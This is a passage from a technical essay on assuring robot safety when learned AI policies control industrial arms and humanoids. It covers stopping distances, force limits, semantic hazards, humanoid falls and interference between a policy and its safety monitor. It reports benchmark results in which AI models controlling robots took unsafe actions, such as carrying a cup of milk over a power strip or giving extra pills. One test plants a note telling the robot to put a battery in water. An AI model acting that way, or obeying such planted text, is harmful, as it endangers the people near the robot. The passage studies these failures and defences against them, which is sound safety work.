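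The SR-1 from Sensory Robotics measures distance with light and builds a three-dimensional safety zone around an existing industrial robot. The robot slows as a person approaches and stops if someone or something comes too close. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* reports that the system is certified under the robot standard UL 1740 and validated to PL d. Its rate of dangerous failures is 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in about 660 years of continuous operation, which is 17% of the upper limit for PL d.

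These sensors are a serious alternative to the learned detector. Unlike an ordinary laser scanner, which monitors a single plane, they can detect an arm reaching over a table or a person bending into the robot's path. Sandven recommends keeping such a certified sensor completely separate from AI perception, so that a mistake by the AI can't disable the safety function. The advice serves Sonair's interests, but it also fits the partition well.

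Their disadvantage in the example hall is that they would stop the arm for delivery carts. Whether that justifies a learned detector depends on how often carts pass. If 20 carts an hour each stop the arm for ten seconds, it loses 200 seconds an hour, or about 6% of its working time. Many factories would accept that to avoid proving a miss rate of one in a million. With a cart every minute, the loss would be 17%, and a learned detector would be worth more effort.

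### A learned safety monitor on a production line

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Neuromeka, a South Korean robot company, used learning both to perform the robot's task and to protect workers. They tested the system on Neuromeka's own production line for electric motors, where a two-armed robot picked up each motor, inserted three cables into holes with a clearance of 0.3 to 0.6 mm, and soldered them.

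Their system uses a conventional program, rather than an end-to-end policy, to control the order of the steps and replay fixed movements where these are good enough. Small learned controllers, each trained on less than 20 minutes of real data, handle only grasping, inserting and positioning the soldering iron. In separate tests of 150 trials per task, these controllers succeeded more than 99% of the time. A fine-tuned version of the general policy π0.5 did worse with the same amount of data. Kim and colleagues also found purely end-to-end policies hard to validate in a factory. These results suggest that dividing the work into small, testable functions can help with productivity as well as safety, at least for a task that is easy to divide.

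The robot built 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence around it. It completed 322 of 324 cable operations correctly, or 99.4%. An average cycle took 159 seconds, compared with 141 for experienced workers. At 159 seconds each, 108 motors take 4 hours and 46 minutes, so safety pauses, slowdowns and other interruptions took up only about 24 minutes.

The learned safety monitor uses a 3D lidar sensor. Ten times a second, a neural network estimates which 5 cm cubes of space contain an obstacle. If obstacles fill more than 0.1% of the stop zone, the robot stops. If they fill more than 0.1% of the surrounding slow-down zone, it slows to 70% of its normal speed.

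This monitor doesn't need a definition of "person" either. Kim and colleagues trained it mainly in simulation, with moving boxes of random sizes as obstacles, then added less than eight minutes of real recordings to correct false alarms. Nobody was present in those recordings, so the correct output was always "no obstacle". This method reduces false alarms with little real data, but it might also make the network too likely to report real scenes as empty. A safety assessment would have to test for this with real people.

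The 0.1% threshold also needs testing. In a zone of one cubic metre, it equals eight cubes, or one litre. In a zone several times larger, a single hand might not trigger a stop.

The slow-down zone extends only 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, and a worker walking at 1.6 m/s crosses it in less than 0.4 s. The researchers also limit the arms to speeds at which they consider contact acceptable, and the robot stops when it detects a collision. The zones therefore can't be compared directly with the 1.35 m in the example hall, where the aim is to avoid any contact.

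Workers approached the robot every 12 to 15 minutes to load or remove parts, making roughly 21 to 26 visits during the run. Even if the monitor reacted correctly every time, that many visits would show only that its miss rate is below about 11 to 13%, at 95% confidence. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype that they validated in a factory, and leave certification to future work.

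## What harm can the robot still do when the person detector works?

If the person detector in the example hall never misses anyone, the arm always begins to stop when a worker is 1.35 m away. That deals with the risk of the moving arm hitting someone who walks up to it, but the harms listed in the table remain. Some of these cases come from homes and care work, where developers also hope to use end-to-end policies.

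| Harm | Case | Bounded function that could help | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact that the task requires | Putting a tool in a worker's hand | Limits on force and pressure | Blades and hot surfaces |
| Dropped, thrown or spilled objects | A jar slips from the gripper | Grip sensor, gripper that stays closed without power | A jar that the gripper crushes |
| Harm that depends on meaning | Bringing the wrong medicine | Barcode check | Too many of the right pills |
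| Fire after the person has left | A heater left on beside cloth | Timer or temperature cut-off | Heat sources without one |
| Faulty work | A badly soldered cable in a motor | Electrical test before delivery | A joint that cracks months later |
| Damage to property | Throwing away a ring | Force limits, forbidden zones | Valuables that the robot handles gently |
| A stop that is itself dangerous | A humanoid falls over, or a care robot stops while lifting someone | Balancing program, brakes, backup power | Situations in which standing still or holding on does harm |

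### Tasks that require contact

In the example hall, the arm may not move towards a worker less than about half a metre away. The worker could take a screwdriver from the stopped arm if the gripper let go, but the arm couldn't put it in their hand or help them carry a heavy panel. Quartz quotes Amit Goel, a product manager at NVIDIA, as saying that stopping for obstacles is "not enough for a humanoid robot". NVIDIA has a commercial interest because it sells an alternative, but Goel is right that distance monitoring rules out this kind of work.

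ISO/TS 15066 allows such contact under a second method, power and force limiting, as long as the robot stays within the force and pressure limits for each body part. Tonola and colleagues give the formula that turns a force limit into a speed limit:

v_max = (F_max / √k) · √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The last column of the table applies the formula to an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg, using the limits for a brief impact.

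| Body part | Force limit if clamped | Force limit for a brief impact | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 1.4 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |
| Thigh | 220 N | 440 N | 0.66 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | No impact allowed | None |

The arm's speed limit is twice as high for hitting a hand as for hitting the chest, although the force limits are the same, because a hand is light and gives way.

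These limits only make sense for a blunt robot. The pressure limit for the palm is 260 N per square centimetre. If a knife edge 0.02 mm wide touches the palm along 5 cm, the contact area is 0.01 cm², so a push of 10 N, far below the force limit, produces 1,000 N per square centimetre. A hot pan can burn someone without any force, and neither limit covers temperature.

A factory could deal with blades by letting the gripper pick up only tools with guards. For hot objects, it could put a temperature sensor in the gripper's fingers and block any handover above a set temperature. But if the gripper is holding a pan by the handle, the sensor would measure the handle, which may be cool while the base is at 200 °C.

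*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested whether several general-purpose AI models could control a real robot arm to hand a small knife to a person. None of the four strongest models managed a safe handover, with or without added safety checks. Some moved the knife far away from the hand, and others never started. This avoided injuries, but suggests that caution alone won't produce a robot that can pass tools.

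When people and robots share a table, contact also happens by accident. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight policies on collision-free recordings and tested them in simulation. In the hardest tasks where the robot had to avoid a human hand holding an object, the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 51% of runs and collided in 10%. A conventional motion planner that knew the exact position of every object succeeded in 87% and never collided. Training π0.5 on ten times as many demonstrations had lowered its collision rate only from 12.7% to 10%.

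*Tripwire* (2026) counted contacts in 168 scenes where a person disturbed a robot at work. With the policy alone, the robot touched the person in 86 scenes. A supervising AI agent reduced this to 66, and an agent that wrote its own conditions for interrupting the policy reduced it to 32, which is still almost one scene in five. Force limits could make many of these contacts harmless if the gripper is empty or holds something blunt.

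### Objects that leave the gripper

The protective distance helps protect the worker from dropped objects. If a bracket slips out of the gripper at 1.0 m/s from a height of 1.5 m, it lands about 0.55 m away, well short of a worker at 1.35 m. The speed limit also restricts how far the arm can throw a part. When the worker is 2 m away, the arm is allowed to move towards them at 1.6 m/s, and a part released horizontally at that speed from the same height lands 0.9 m away.

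A round part can roll, a glass jar can shatter, and spilled solvent can spread across the floor. A worker may slip on the solvent an hour later, when the arm isn't moving.

The safety stop can itself cause a spill. When the arm brakes at 3.3 m/s², the surface of the liquid in an open cup tilts by about 19 degrees. In a cup 8 cm wide, the liquid rises by nearly 1.4 cm at the front edge, and sloshing raises it further. A cup of hot coffee filled to within a centimetre of the rim would spill whenever someone triggered a stop. The stop still prevents the worse accident, and a lid would prevent the spill, provided someone had foreseen the need for one.

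A spring that keeps the gripper closed during a power failure is a simple bounded function, and a sensor in the fingers can detect slipping. How often they would have to act depends on how well the robot grasps. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that China's first national standards for humanoids, in force from April 2027, set minimum success rates for picking things up with one arm of 90% for rigid objects and 85% for objects that deform or break easily. A robot could therefore meet the standard while failing one in ten grasps of rigid objects. Not every failed grasp drops something, but at that rate the other protective measures would still have to act often.

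Some spills are dangerous only because of what the liquid lands on. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, a real robot arm controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip. Neither a grip sensor nor a force limit would have stopped it, because the arm was holding the cup securely and touching nobody.

### Harm that depends on what things mean

A robot can stay within every distance and force limit and still give someone the wrong pills. Researchers use the term semantic safety for cases where the danger depends on what an object is, who receives it or where it ends up.

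In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of tasks, one safe and one hazardous, that need nearly the same movements, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They trained policies only on the safe tasks, then gave them the hazardous instructions. For tests on a real arm, they used π0, with a soft mannequin as the baby and harmless substitutes for other dangers. They ran each hazardous task 100 times, then repeated the tests with a policy also trained to refuse.

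| Task | Safe version completed | Hazardous version completed | Hazardous version after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Without refusal training, the policy completed the hazardous tasks almost as often as the safe ones. When it failed, this was mostly because it lacked skill, not because it avoided the hazard. Completion rates also don't show how often a policy comes close to causing an accident. In a simulation of the hazardous outlet task, two other policies finished about equally often (34% and 36%), but the first reached the point just before the accident in 62% of runs and the second in 46%. As such policies become more skilful,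 they will probably complete more hazardous tasks unless developers also train them to refuse.

For the refusal training, Chen and colleagues added an equal number of recordings in which the robot approaches the object and then withdraws. The improvement was large, and the policy became no worse at the safe tasks. But zero accidents in 100 trials only supports an accident rate below about 3%. The same system also generated the training examples and the test tasks, so the result provides little evidence about hazards that nobody listed. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs of tasks that look very similar, such as the two versions of the baby task.

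They also tried something closer to a separate safety function, an AI model that looks at the image and the instruction and can hold the robot still. On average, it caught 77% of hazards and wrongly blocked 10% of safe tasks. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 93% of the hazards to people, but none of the hazards to property. In the fire category, it wrongly blocked a third of the safe tasks.

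Zhu and colleagues went further with three such checks, which they call gates. The first examines the instruction before the robot starts, the second examines each planned action, and the third examines certain steps just before they happen. Each gate sends the current camera images to a fast decision model, which returns a safety score between 0 and 1. If the score is too low, the gate blocks that task, action or step.

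The tests cover 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. In one, a cat jumps into a laundry basket as the robot is about to drop a dumbbell there. Another includes a note with instructions for the robot to put a battery in water. General-purpose AI models plan the robots' actions one at a time, so the tests don't cover end-to-end policies trained on robot movements. The table gives the share of runs that ended in harm or came close to it, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

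| Model | Simulation | Simulation with gates | Real arm | Real arm with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 15.4% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 38.5% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 23.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 76.9% | 38.5% |

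Together, the gates and a written safety policy given to the planning model reduced harm for every model. But each result on the real arm comes from only 13 runs, so where no harm was observed, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. The third gate covers only opening the gripper and pouring, so nothing intervenes if a cup tips over during a long movement that the second gate has already approved.

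In one simulated failure, similar to the medicine case, Gemini 4 Argon put several pills into a cup although the user was allowed only one. A barcode check would have passed the pills because they were the right medicine. A dispenser that releases one pill at a time would have prevented the error mechanically.

AI models have often been better at describing dangers than at acting on them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) turned reports from US hospital emergency departments into test scenarios. The best models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in 92% of written scenarios, but the top score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. In another test, models received rules for a particular robot body, such as a maximum weight, and had to point at objects in an image that the robot could safely lift. Even the best model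 broke the rules in 38.6% of cases.

Newer models have replaced these, and Google's developers report clear gains. But in 2026, Cui and colleagues found that two specialised robot models, which reason about a scene without moving the robot, still refused only 20% and 36% of the most subtly dangerous instructions.

### Damage that appears later

A person detector also can't prevent accidents that happen after the robot has finished. Suppose nobody is near a home robot as it tidies a room, hangs a blanket over a chair beside a running heater and leaves. The blanket could later catch fire. A temperature cut-off in the heater may prevent this, and the robot could have a rule against putting cloth within a metre of any known heat source. But the rule would miss a halogen lamp that wasn't on the list.

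In a factory, the delayed harm usually comes from the product. Neuromeka's robot, for example, failed in two of 324 cable operations on its motor line. An electrical test would find a loose cable before the motor left the factory, but it might not find a weak soldered joint that breaks after a year of vibration in a customer's machine. Factories already check for this kind of fault, whether a person or a robot made the product. An end-to-end policy makes these checks harder to plan because it may make mistakes that no human worker would.

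Checking finished work could become a bounded function for a learned model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that watches video of a robot's work and looks for spills, slips and misaligned parts. It sorted video frames into five stages of progress with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. It was better at finding the moment when something should happen, such as when to stop pouring, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a robot pours coffee at 50 ml a second, stopping that late would add about 50 ml too much. A camera system built to check one kind of part would probably do far better, because it would have to answer only one question about one object.

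The partition does even less to prevent damage to property, since the arm in the example hall doesn't stop for carts. Limits on force and movement space would prevent the crudest damage, such as when Grok 4.7 hit the tabletop and the robot's wrist camera in Zhu and colleagues' trials. They wouldn't stop the robot from gently placing a ring in the rubbish. A household could protect itself better against that by keeping the rubbish for a day before emptying it.

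### Robots that can't simply stop

The partition relies on a stopped robot being safe, but a humanoid falls over if it loses power. If a 1.75 m tall humanoid topples like a rigid pole, its head lands 1.75 m from its feet, so it could hit a worker 1.35 m away, the distance in the running example. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.3 s, and the head reaches about 7 m/s. A worker who keeps walking towards the robot during the 0.2 s reaction time and the fall covers another 2.4 m. With the usual 0.20 m for measurement error and intrusion, the required distance is 4.35 m. Real knees and hips fold when the motors lose power, which probably reduces how far the falling robot reaches, but a raised arm or a carried box increases it.

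The speed limits proposed for humanoids apply to walking, so they don't control how fast a robot falls. Beijing Daily reports that the Chinese standards recommend at most 0.5 m/s near people.

Engineers therefore have to define a different kind of stop. Ding and colleagues require their humanoid to reach a stable, balanced standstill after a stop command and stay there until someone resets it by hand. It must also stand still if the radio link fails. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a learned monitor that predicts whether a robot would stop safely this way from its current position and speed.

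*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that learns both the stop and the prediction. In simulation, the system brought a humanoid to a stable stand from 96.4% of about 180,000 starting positions and failed from the other 6,500 or so. The starting positions were unlike those in its training, so the failure rate in ordinary work should be lower. But at one stop an hour, even one failure in 10,000 stops would be 100 times the rate PL d allows.

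During a fast run or a sharp turn, forcing the robot to stop and stay upright can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way. The better choice may also depend on where people are standing, which the person detector could supply. A simpler measure is to forbid movements that the robot can't stop from, though this would make it somewhat slower.

A care robot lifting someone out of bed can't always keep them safe by stopping. If the power fails, brakes can hold the person's weight, and a hand crank or backup battery can lower them. But if the person is slipping out of the sling or struggling to breathe, holding still and letting go are both dangerous. Even a perfect person detector doesn't help, because it would correctly report a person throughout the task. Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robot models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, in the model card for *Gemini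 Robotics ER 2* (2026).

### Where ISO 25785-1 stands

IEEE (2025), the international engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without power. In the proposal for a new standard, ISO explained why existing standards don't fully cover self-balancing robots: the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

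ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. By mid-2026, ISO had sent a committee draft to its members for comment, which is still an early stage. Novanta, which belongs to the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* and describes a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a parallel European version, which began in January 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that none of five planned ISO documents on humanoid and legged robots had appeared.

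The draft covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out hazards from dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. Requirements for complete installations will follow in a second part. Novanta describes the aim as defining safety outcomes and letting manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That seems sensible while the technology is changing, but it gives an assessor less to check than a required distance or a maximum fall rate would.

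### A fenced cell, a warehouse and a home

The share of total risk that the partition covers depends heavily on where the robot works. No study has measured this share, so the third row of the table is a judgement.

| | Fenced cell | Warehouse | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| People near the robot | Trained workers, rarely | Trained staff, often | Residents, children, guests, most of the time |
| Objects | A few known parts | Many packages, mostly closed | Knives, medicines, hot food, heaters |
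| Share of the risk that the partition covers | Most | Perhaps half | A small part |
| Main remaining harms | Faulty products, ejected parts | Dropped loads, unstable stacks, falling humanoids | Contact, burns, poisoning, fire |

In a fenced cell, people get hurt mainly by being inside while the robot moves. A switch on the gate can prevent that without a learned model. The example hall has no fence, but its risks are otherwise similar, since the arm is fixed in place and handles only metal brackets.

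A warehouse robot carries loads above people's feet and sometimes their heads. Stopping in time prevents collisions, which are surely a large part of the danger, but a pallet the robot stacked badly can still collapse the next morning.

At home, the partition would stop the robot too often to be useful. In a 3 by 4 metre kitchen, a circle with a radius of 1.35 m around a robot in the middle covers almost half the floor, so a robot that stopped whenever someone entered it would get little done while the family was cooking.

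Fatal accidents at home also tend not to involve a moving machine. Jindal and colleagues cite the US National Safety Council, which counted nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in 2023. More than half of such deaths typically happen at home, and the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. These figures describe homes without robots, so we can't use them to predict how much harm robots would add. But a robot that handles food, medicines and hot water can contribute to most of these dangers.

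### More bounded functions or an assured policy?

Some engineers would add more bounded functions, such as a slip sensor in the gripper, a medicine cabinet that releases one pill at a time, and a locked drawer for the kitchen knives. Where no such function fits, the manufacturer would restrict the robot's tasks. For example, a robot that only folds laundry and can't open the kitchen door can't hand anyone a hot pan from the stove. Engineers can test each of these measures separately and still keep changing the policy.

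Zhu and colleagues' gates give this position some support, even for harms that depend on meaning. The gates worked with models that the researchers couldn't inspect or retrain, and lengthened the average run by less than 2%.

But a gate that judges meaning has a less bounded task than a person detector. To decide whether a cup may pass over an object, it has to recognise the cup, its contents and whatever lies below, and predict what would happen if they came into contact. The need for these abilities is much of what makes the policy itself so hard to assure. Zhu and colleagues also found that weaker models proposed more unsafe actions and that some of these got through the gates, so the protection depended partly on the model proposing the actions.

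Judging whether such a gate is right is also harder than judging whether an image contains a person. Jindal and colleagues asked five people about each injury scenario and discarded the scenarios where the answers differed too much. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a home robot will encounter situations like these too.

The opposing position is that these remaining harms are the main risk in homes, so somebody has to assure the policy itself. Chen and colleagues' refusal training is a step toward this, because it changes what the policy does instead of relying on a second model to catch unsafe actions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new Google test of whether the model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

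Nobody can yet provide the assurance that this position calls for. *ARC* (2026) argues that a good score on such tests doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes several layers of protection, none of them perfect, and notes that the models' ability to stop work when a person enters the area is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

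The case for more bounded functions is strong in a fenced cell or a hall like the one in the example, because there are few objects and an engineer can list most of what could go wrong. Warehouses are harder, mainly because loads and robots can fall, but the hazards are still physical and measurable. In homes, the critics are right about where most of the risk lies. Nobody can yet assure a general policy to the standard they demand, so a manufacturer who wants to sell a home robot now has to restrict what it does. Folding laundry seems manageable at low force and speed, but cooking and handing out medicine don't.

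## Can the unassured policy weaken the safety function?

The partition works only if the safety function performs equally well whatever the policy does. In the example hall, engineers calculated the 1.35 m stopping distance and the required miss rate from assumptions about the arm's load, the number of approaches and the cameras' view. But the policy decides what the arm picks up, where it moves and what it holds in front of the cameras. The policy can therefore break these assumptions during normal operation, even if the detector has no fault and nobody attacks the system.

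### Interference and common causes

Freedom from interference means that a fault in one part of a system can't make another part fail. If the policy's software takes up memory that the detector needs and this delays the detector's output, the detector isn't free from interference. In a common-cause failure, one event disables two parts, although neither affects the other. For example, one blown fuse can switch off two cameras.

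Duplicating a part helps less when a single cause can make both copies fail. Suppose two relays each fail dangerously 10⁻⁶ times an hour, and 2% of these failures affect both at once. The pair then fails dangerously at least 2 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, even if independent failures almost never coincide.

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers can often prevent hardware and software faults from spreading. Performance weaknesses that two systems share are harder to deal with. Using different kinds of sensors reduces these weaknesses but doesn't eliminate them.

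### Sharing cameras and processors

The cheapest design for the example hall would have the policy and the detector share three ceiling cameras. The policy's software might then shorten the exposure time to get sharper images of a moving bracket. This would darken the images, perhaps too much for the detector's operational design domain. To prevent this, the factory can let only the detector's software change the camera settings and send the policy a copy of the images. This adds very little cost, though the policy then has to use settings chosen for a different task.

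Sharing a processor can slow the detector even when everything works. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, measured this kind of delay on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. They ran four routine tasks on the main processor, including estimating distances from two camera images and updating a map of nearby obstacles. The tasks ran 1.7 to 2.5 times slower while a language model generated text on the graphics processor. On a server with separate memory for the graphics processor, the tasks didn't slow down. Restricting the language model to a sixth of the graphics processor's computing units helped little, because the bottleneck was memory access.

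Suppose computation accounts for 0.1 s of the 0.2 s reaction time in the example hall. If the computation took 2.5 times as long, the reaction time would rise to 0.35 s and the required distance to 1.74 m.

Zhang and Ma's remedy is a scheduler that pauses the AI model when urgent tasks need the memory. It met their target of at most 2% late results. That rate may be fine for many robot tasks, but at ten images a second it allows up to 720 late results an hour. A safety controller should treat each late result as a possible person, so the arm would hardly move.

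A learned detector usually runs on the same graphics processor as the policy. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, ran pairs of neural networks on several NVIDIA processors and counted late results. On a data-centre processor, hardware partitions kept late results close to zero for medium-sized networks. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a much smaller board, they could use only a software partition, which reserves computing units but not memory. Running two networks together pushed the board to its power limit of about 20 W, and its clock speed repeatedly dropped to about half. On a larger board with more power, the software partition worked almost as well as the hardware one.

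Partitioning also reduces speed. With half of the small board's computing units, the image network ResNet18 processed 70 images a second instead of 127. A factory that divides a processor this way slows the policy even when the detector is idle.

NVIDIA's robot safety module has the isolated safety processor described earlier, and developers can also divide the module into virtual machines, one for AI and another for safety-critical functions. But in the trailer-loading concept, only the final decision runs on the isolated processor, and the learned detector runs elsewhere. The module has the same memory bandwidth as the DGX Spark, 273 GB per second, so a policy on the same module might slow the detector similarly. The manufacturer would have to measure this under the heaviest possible load.

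Running the detector on a separate computer avoids most of these problems. A fixed factory arm has room for one, but a battery-powered humanoid has less space and energy to spare.

### Sharing a pretrained vision model

Running the policy and the detector on separate computers doesn't help if both fail in the same situations, which can happen when developers build them from the same pretrained vision model. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) adapted several pretrained image models to four tasks, such as recognising clothing or types of land in satellite images. A pretrained model that led to many errors on one task tended to do so on the others.

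This is evidence that weaknesses carry over, but it doesn't show that two adapted models fail on the same image. The researchers tested for shared errors separately, using everyday photographs. Networks of similar design, trained on the same images, often made the same errors, while the errors of some very different designs were only weakly related. Li and colleagues used just 2,000 training images per task and didn't try to make the models accurate, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real person detector.

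A shared blind spot makes accidents more likely, even though it doesn't increase the detector's own miss rate. Suppose the policy steers around 99 people in 100 and the detector finds 99 in 100. If their errors are independent, both fail for one person in 10,000, but if they fail on the same people, both fail for one in 100. The risk assessment should therefore give the policy no credit for avoiding people. Using a different pretrained model for the detector than for the policy is also sensible, even if it means more development work or a less accurate starting point.

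Developers may also want to pass information from the policy to the detector, since a policy trained on far more data might recognise a crouching worker that the detector misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses a related design, in which a verified safety layer backs up a learned system and also takes in information from it. The safety layer can then no longer be assumed free of faults. The formal guarantee still holds if the information comes only from functions independent of the one the safety layer backs up. In the example hall, a simpler rule would be to let the policy request a stop but never cancel one. Mistakes by the policy could then cause unnecessary stops, but they couldn't cancel a stop for a worker the detector had found.

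### Picking up a heavier load

Suppose a worker types an instruction to clear the table, and the policy picks up a full bin instead of a single bracket. The heavier load doubles the arm's stopping time from 0.3 to 0.6 s and its braking distance from 0.15 to 0.30 m.

| Part of the required distance | Usual load | Heavier load |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's walk while the system reacts and brakes | 0.80 m | 1.28 m |
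| Arm's travel before braking | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Arm's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Intrusion and measurement error | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.35 m** | **1.98 m** |

If the controller still triggers the stop at 1.35 m and the worker keeps walking, the arm is moving at about 0.4 m/s when they collide, assuming the cameras measure the distance exactly. The detector finds the worker on time, so even a miss rate of zero wouldn't prevent the contact.

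Robot makers publish the data needed to plan for this. Epson's *Appendix C* gives stopping times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum load, speed and arm extension. *Robot stopping distances according to ISO 10218-1*, part of an ABB specification, warns that additional loads can change the stopping distance.

The 0.6 s in the example is plausible for an industrial arm. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the small IRB 1200 gives at most 0.43 s for a controlled stop at full speed, reach and load. Its *Product specification* (2021) for the IRB 760, which stacks goods on pallets, gives up to 1.19 s, long enough for a worker to walk 1.9 m.

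Engineers usually deal with this by assuming that the arm is always fully stretched and carrying the heaviest permitted load. In the example hall, this would fix the stop distance at 1.98 m. If we treat the arm as a single point, the area in which a person triggers a stop grows from 5.7 to 12.3 m². The factory could instead keep the 1.35 m stop distance and limit the arm's speed towards the worker to 0.62 m/s at that distance.

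A third option is a gripper too weak to lift a full bin. This doesn't slow the arm when it is sorting brackets, but it means the arm can't carry out some instructions. The factory could also measure the load and adjust the distance, but the load sensor would then become part of the safety function and need the same grade.

### Approaching people more often

A policy can also increase risk by bringing the arm near people more often. Suppose the detector misses one approach in 20 million, and there are ten approaches an hour. That gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is within the limit for PL d. Then an update leads the policy to take a shorter path over the walkway, and approaches rise to 100 an hour. At the same miss rate, dangerous failures rise to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which meets only PL b.

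Tests of the policy's success rate wouldn't reveal this, since the brackets still land in the right bins. The miss rate may also rise, because the arm now reaches people who are standing still or crouching at their work, rather than people walking upright across the hall.

Under process-industry guidance reproduced in Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, failures of an ordinary control system shouldn't make the protective system act more often than its designers anticipated. An end-to-end policy can trigger these extra actions during normal operation as well as when it fails.

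The factory can use conventional software to enforce a fixed boundary that keeps the arm away from the walkway, and can lower the speed limit nearby. If a trip normally takes ten seconds and the detour adds half a metre at 1.0 m/s, each trip takes half a second longer and the arm loses about 5% of its output.

The safety controller can also count approaches and halt work if there are too many. If approaches occur at random and average ten an hour, only about one hour in 20,000 will have 25 or more, so a limit of 25 an hour would cause few unnecessary halts. If the rate rose to 100 an hour, the counter would reach that limit in about 15 minutes. However, the counter records only people the detector finds. A light barrier along the walkway would give a more independent count, though it would also count carts.

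### Blocking the cameras

Detectors are more likely to miss people who are partly hidden, and the policy affects how often people are hidden. Suppose a ceiling camera hangs 4 m above the floor and the arm holds a box 0.4 m wide at a height of 2 m. The box hides a strip of floor 0.8 m wide from the camera, enough to conceal a crouching worker. If the arm raises the box to 3 m, the hidden strip widens to 1.6 m.

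Suppose the detector misses half-hidden workers 50 times as often as fully visible ones. If a new way of carrying boxes raises the share of half-hidden workers from 1% to 5%, the overall miss rate more than doubles. If there are also ten times as many approaches, the hourly rate of dangerous failures is 23 times as high as before. This can happen without any change to the detector, even if the tests behind its original miss rate were sound.

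DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, covers sensors that monitor a three-dimensional zone from above. If a large object enters the space between the sensor and the zone, the system must treat this as an intrusion, because it could no longer detect anyone underneath. The equivalent rule in the example hall would be to assume that a person is standing in any nearby space that none of the three cameras can see.

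The arm would then slow down or stop whenever its load hid too much of the floor. The factory can reduce these stops by adding cameras, limiting the size of the boxes or keeping the arm low. Conventional software can use the arm's joint angles to calculate which areas the arm hides, but it also needs the size of the box.

### When stops tempt workers to bypass protection

All these remedies can stop the arm more often or slow it down. If each approach delays the arm by ten seconds, ten approaches an hour use about 3% of working time, but 100 use 28%. False alarms add to the delay, and a worker who has to reach a production target may switch the detector off.

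Workers commonly defeat the safeguards on ordinary machines. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people, mostly safety specialists, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that safeguards are defeated on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where they are defeated permanently. For the wood and metal industries, the estimated total was 39.6%. About half of the respondents knew of a case in which a manager was aware that safeguards had been defeated. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 occupational injuries a year in Germany to manipulated protective devices.

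The survey's percentages are uncertain because they rely on estimates and the organisers recruited respondents partly through trade fairs and social media. Still, they give some reason to prefer contactless protection. Only 14.9% of respondents thought that workers frequently or permanently defeat devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. The most popular of the suggested remedies, chosen by 72.4%, was intelligent safeguards, including cameras that distinguish people from machines. A learned detector that ignores carts could therefore reduce the temptation to defeat safeguards, provided that it doesn't replace the stops caused by carts with false alarms.

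Bypassing the detector even briefly matters more than small improvements in its miss rate. If someone switches it off for 1% of the working time and ten people approach per hour, then on average one person every ten hours approaches without protection. This is as bad as using a detector that never detects 1% of the people who approach.

### What the German virtual-reality study found

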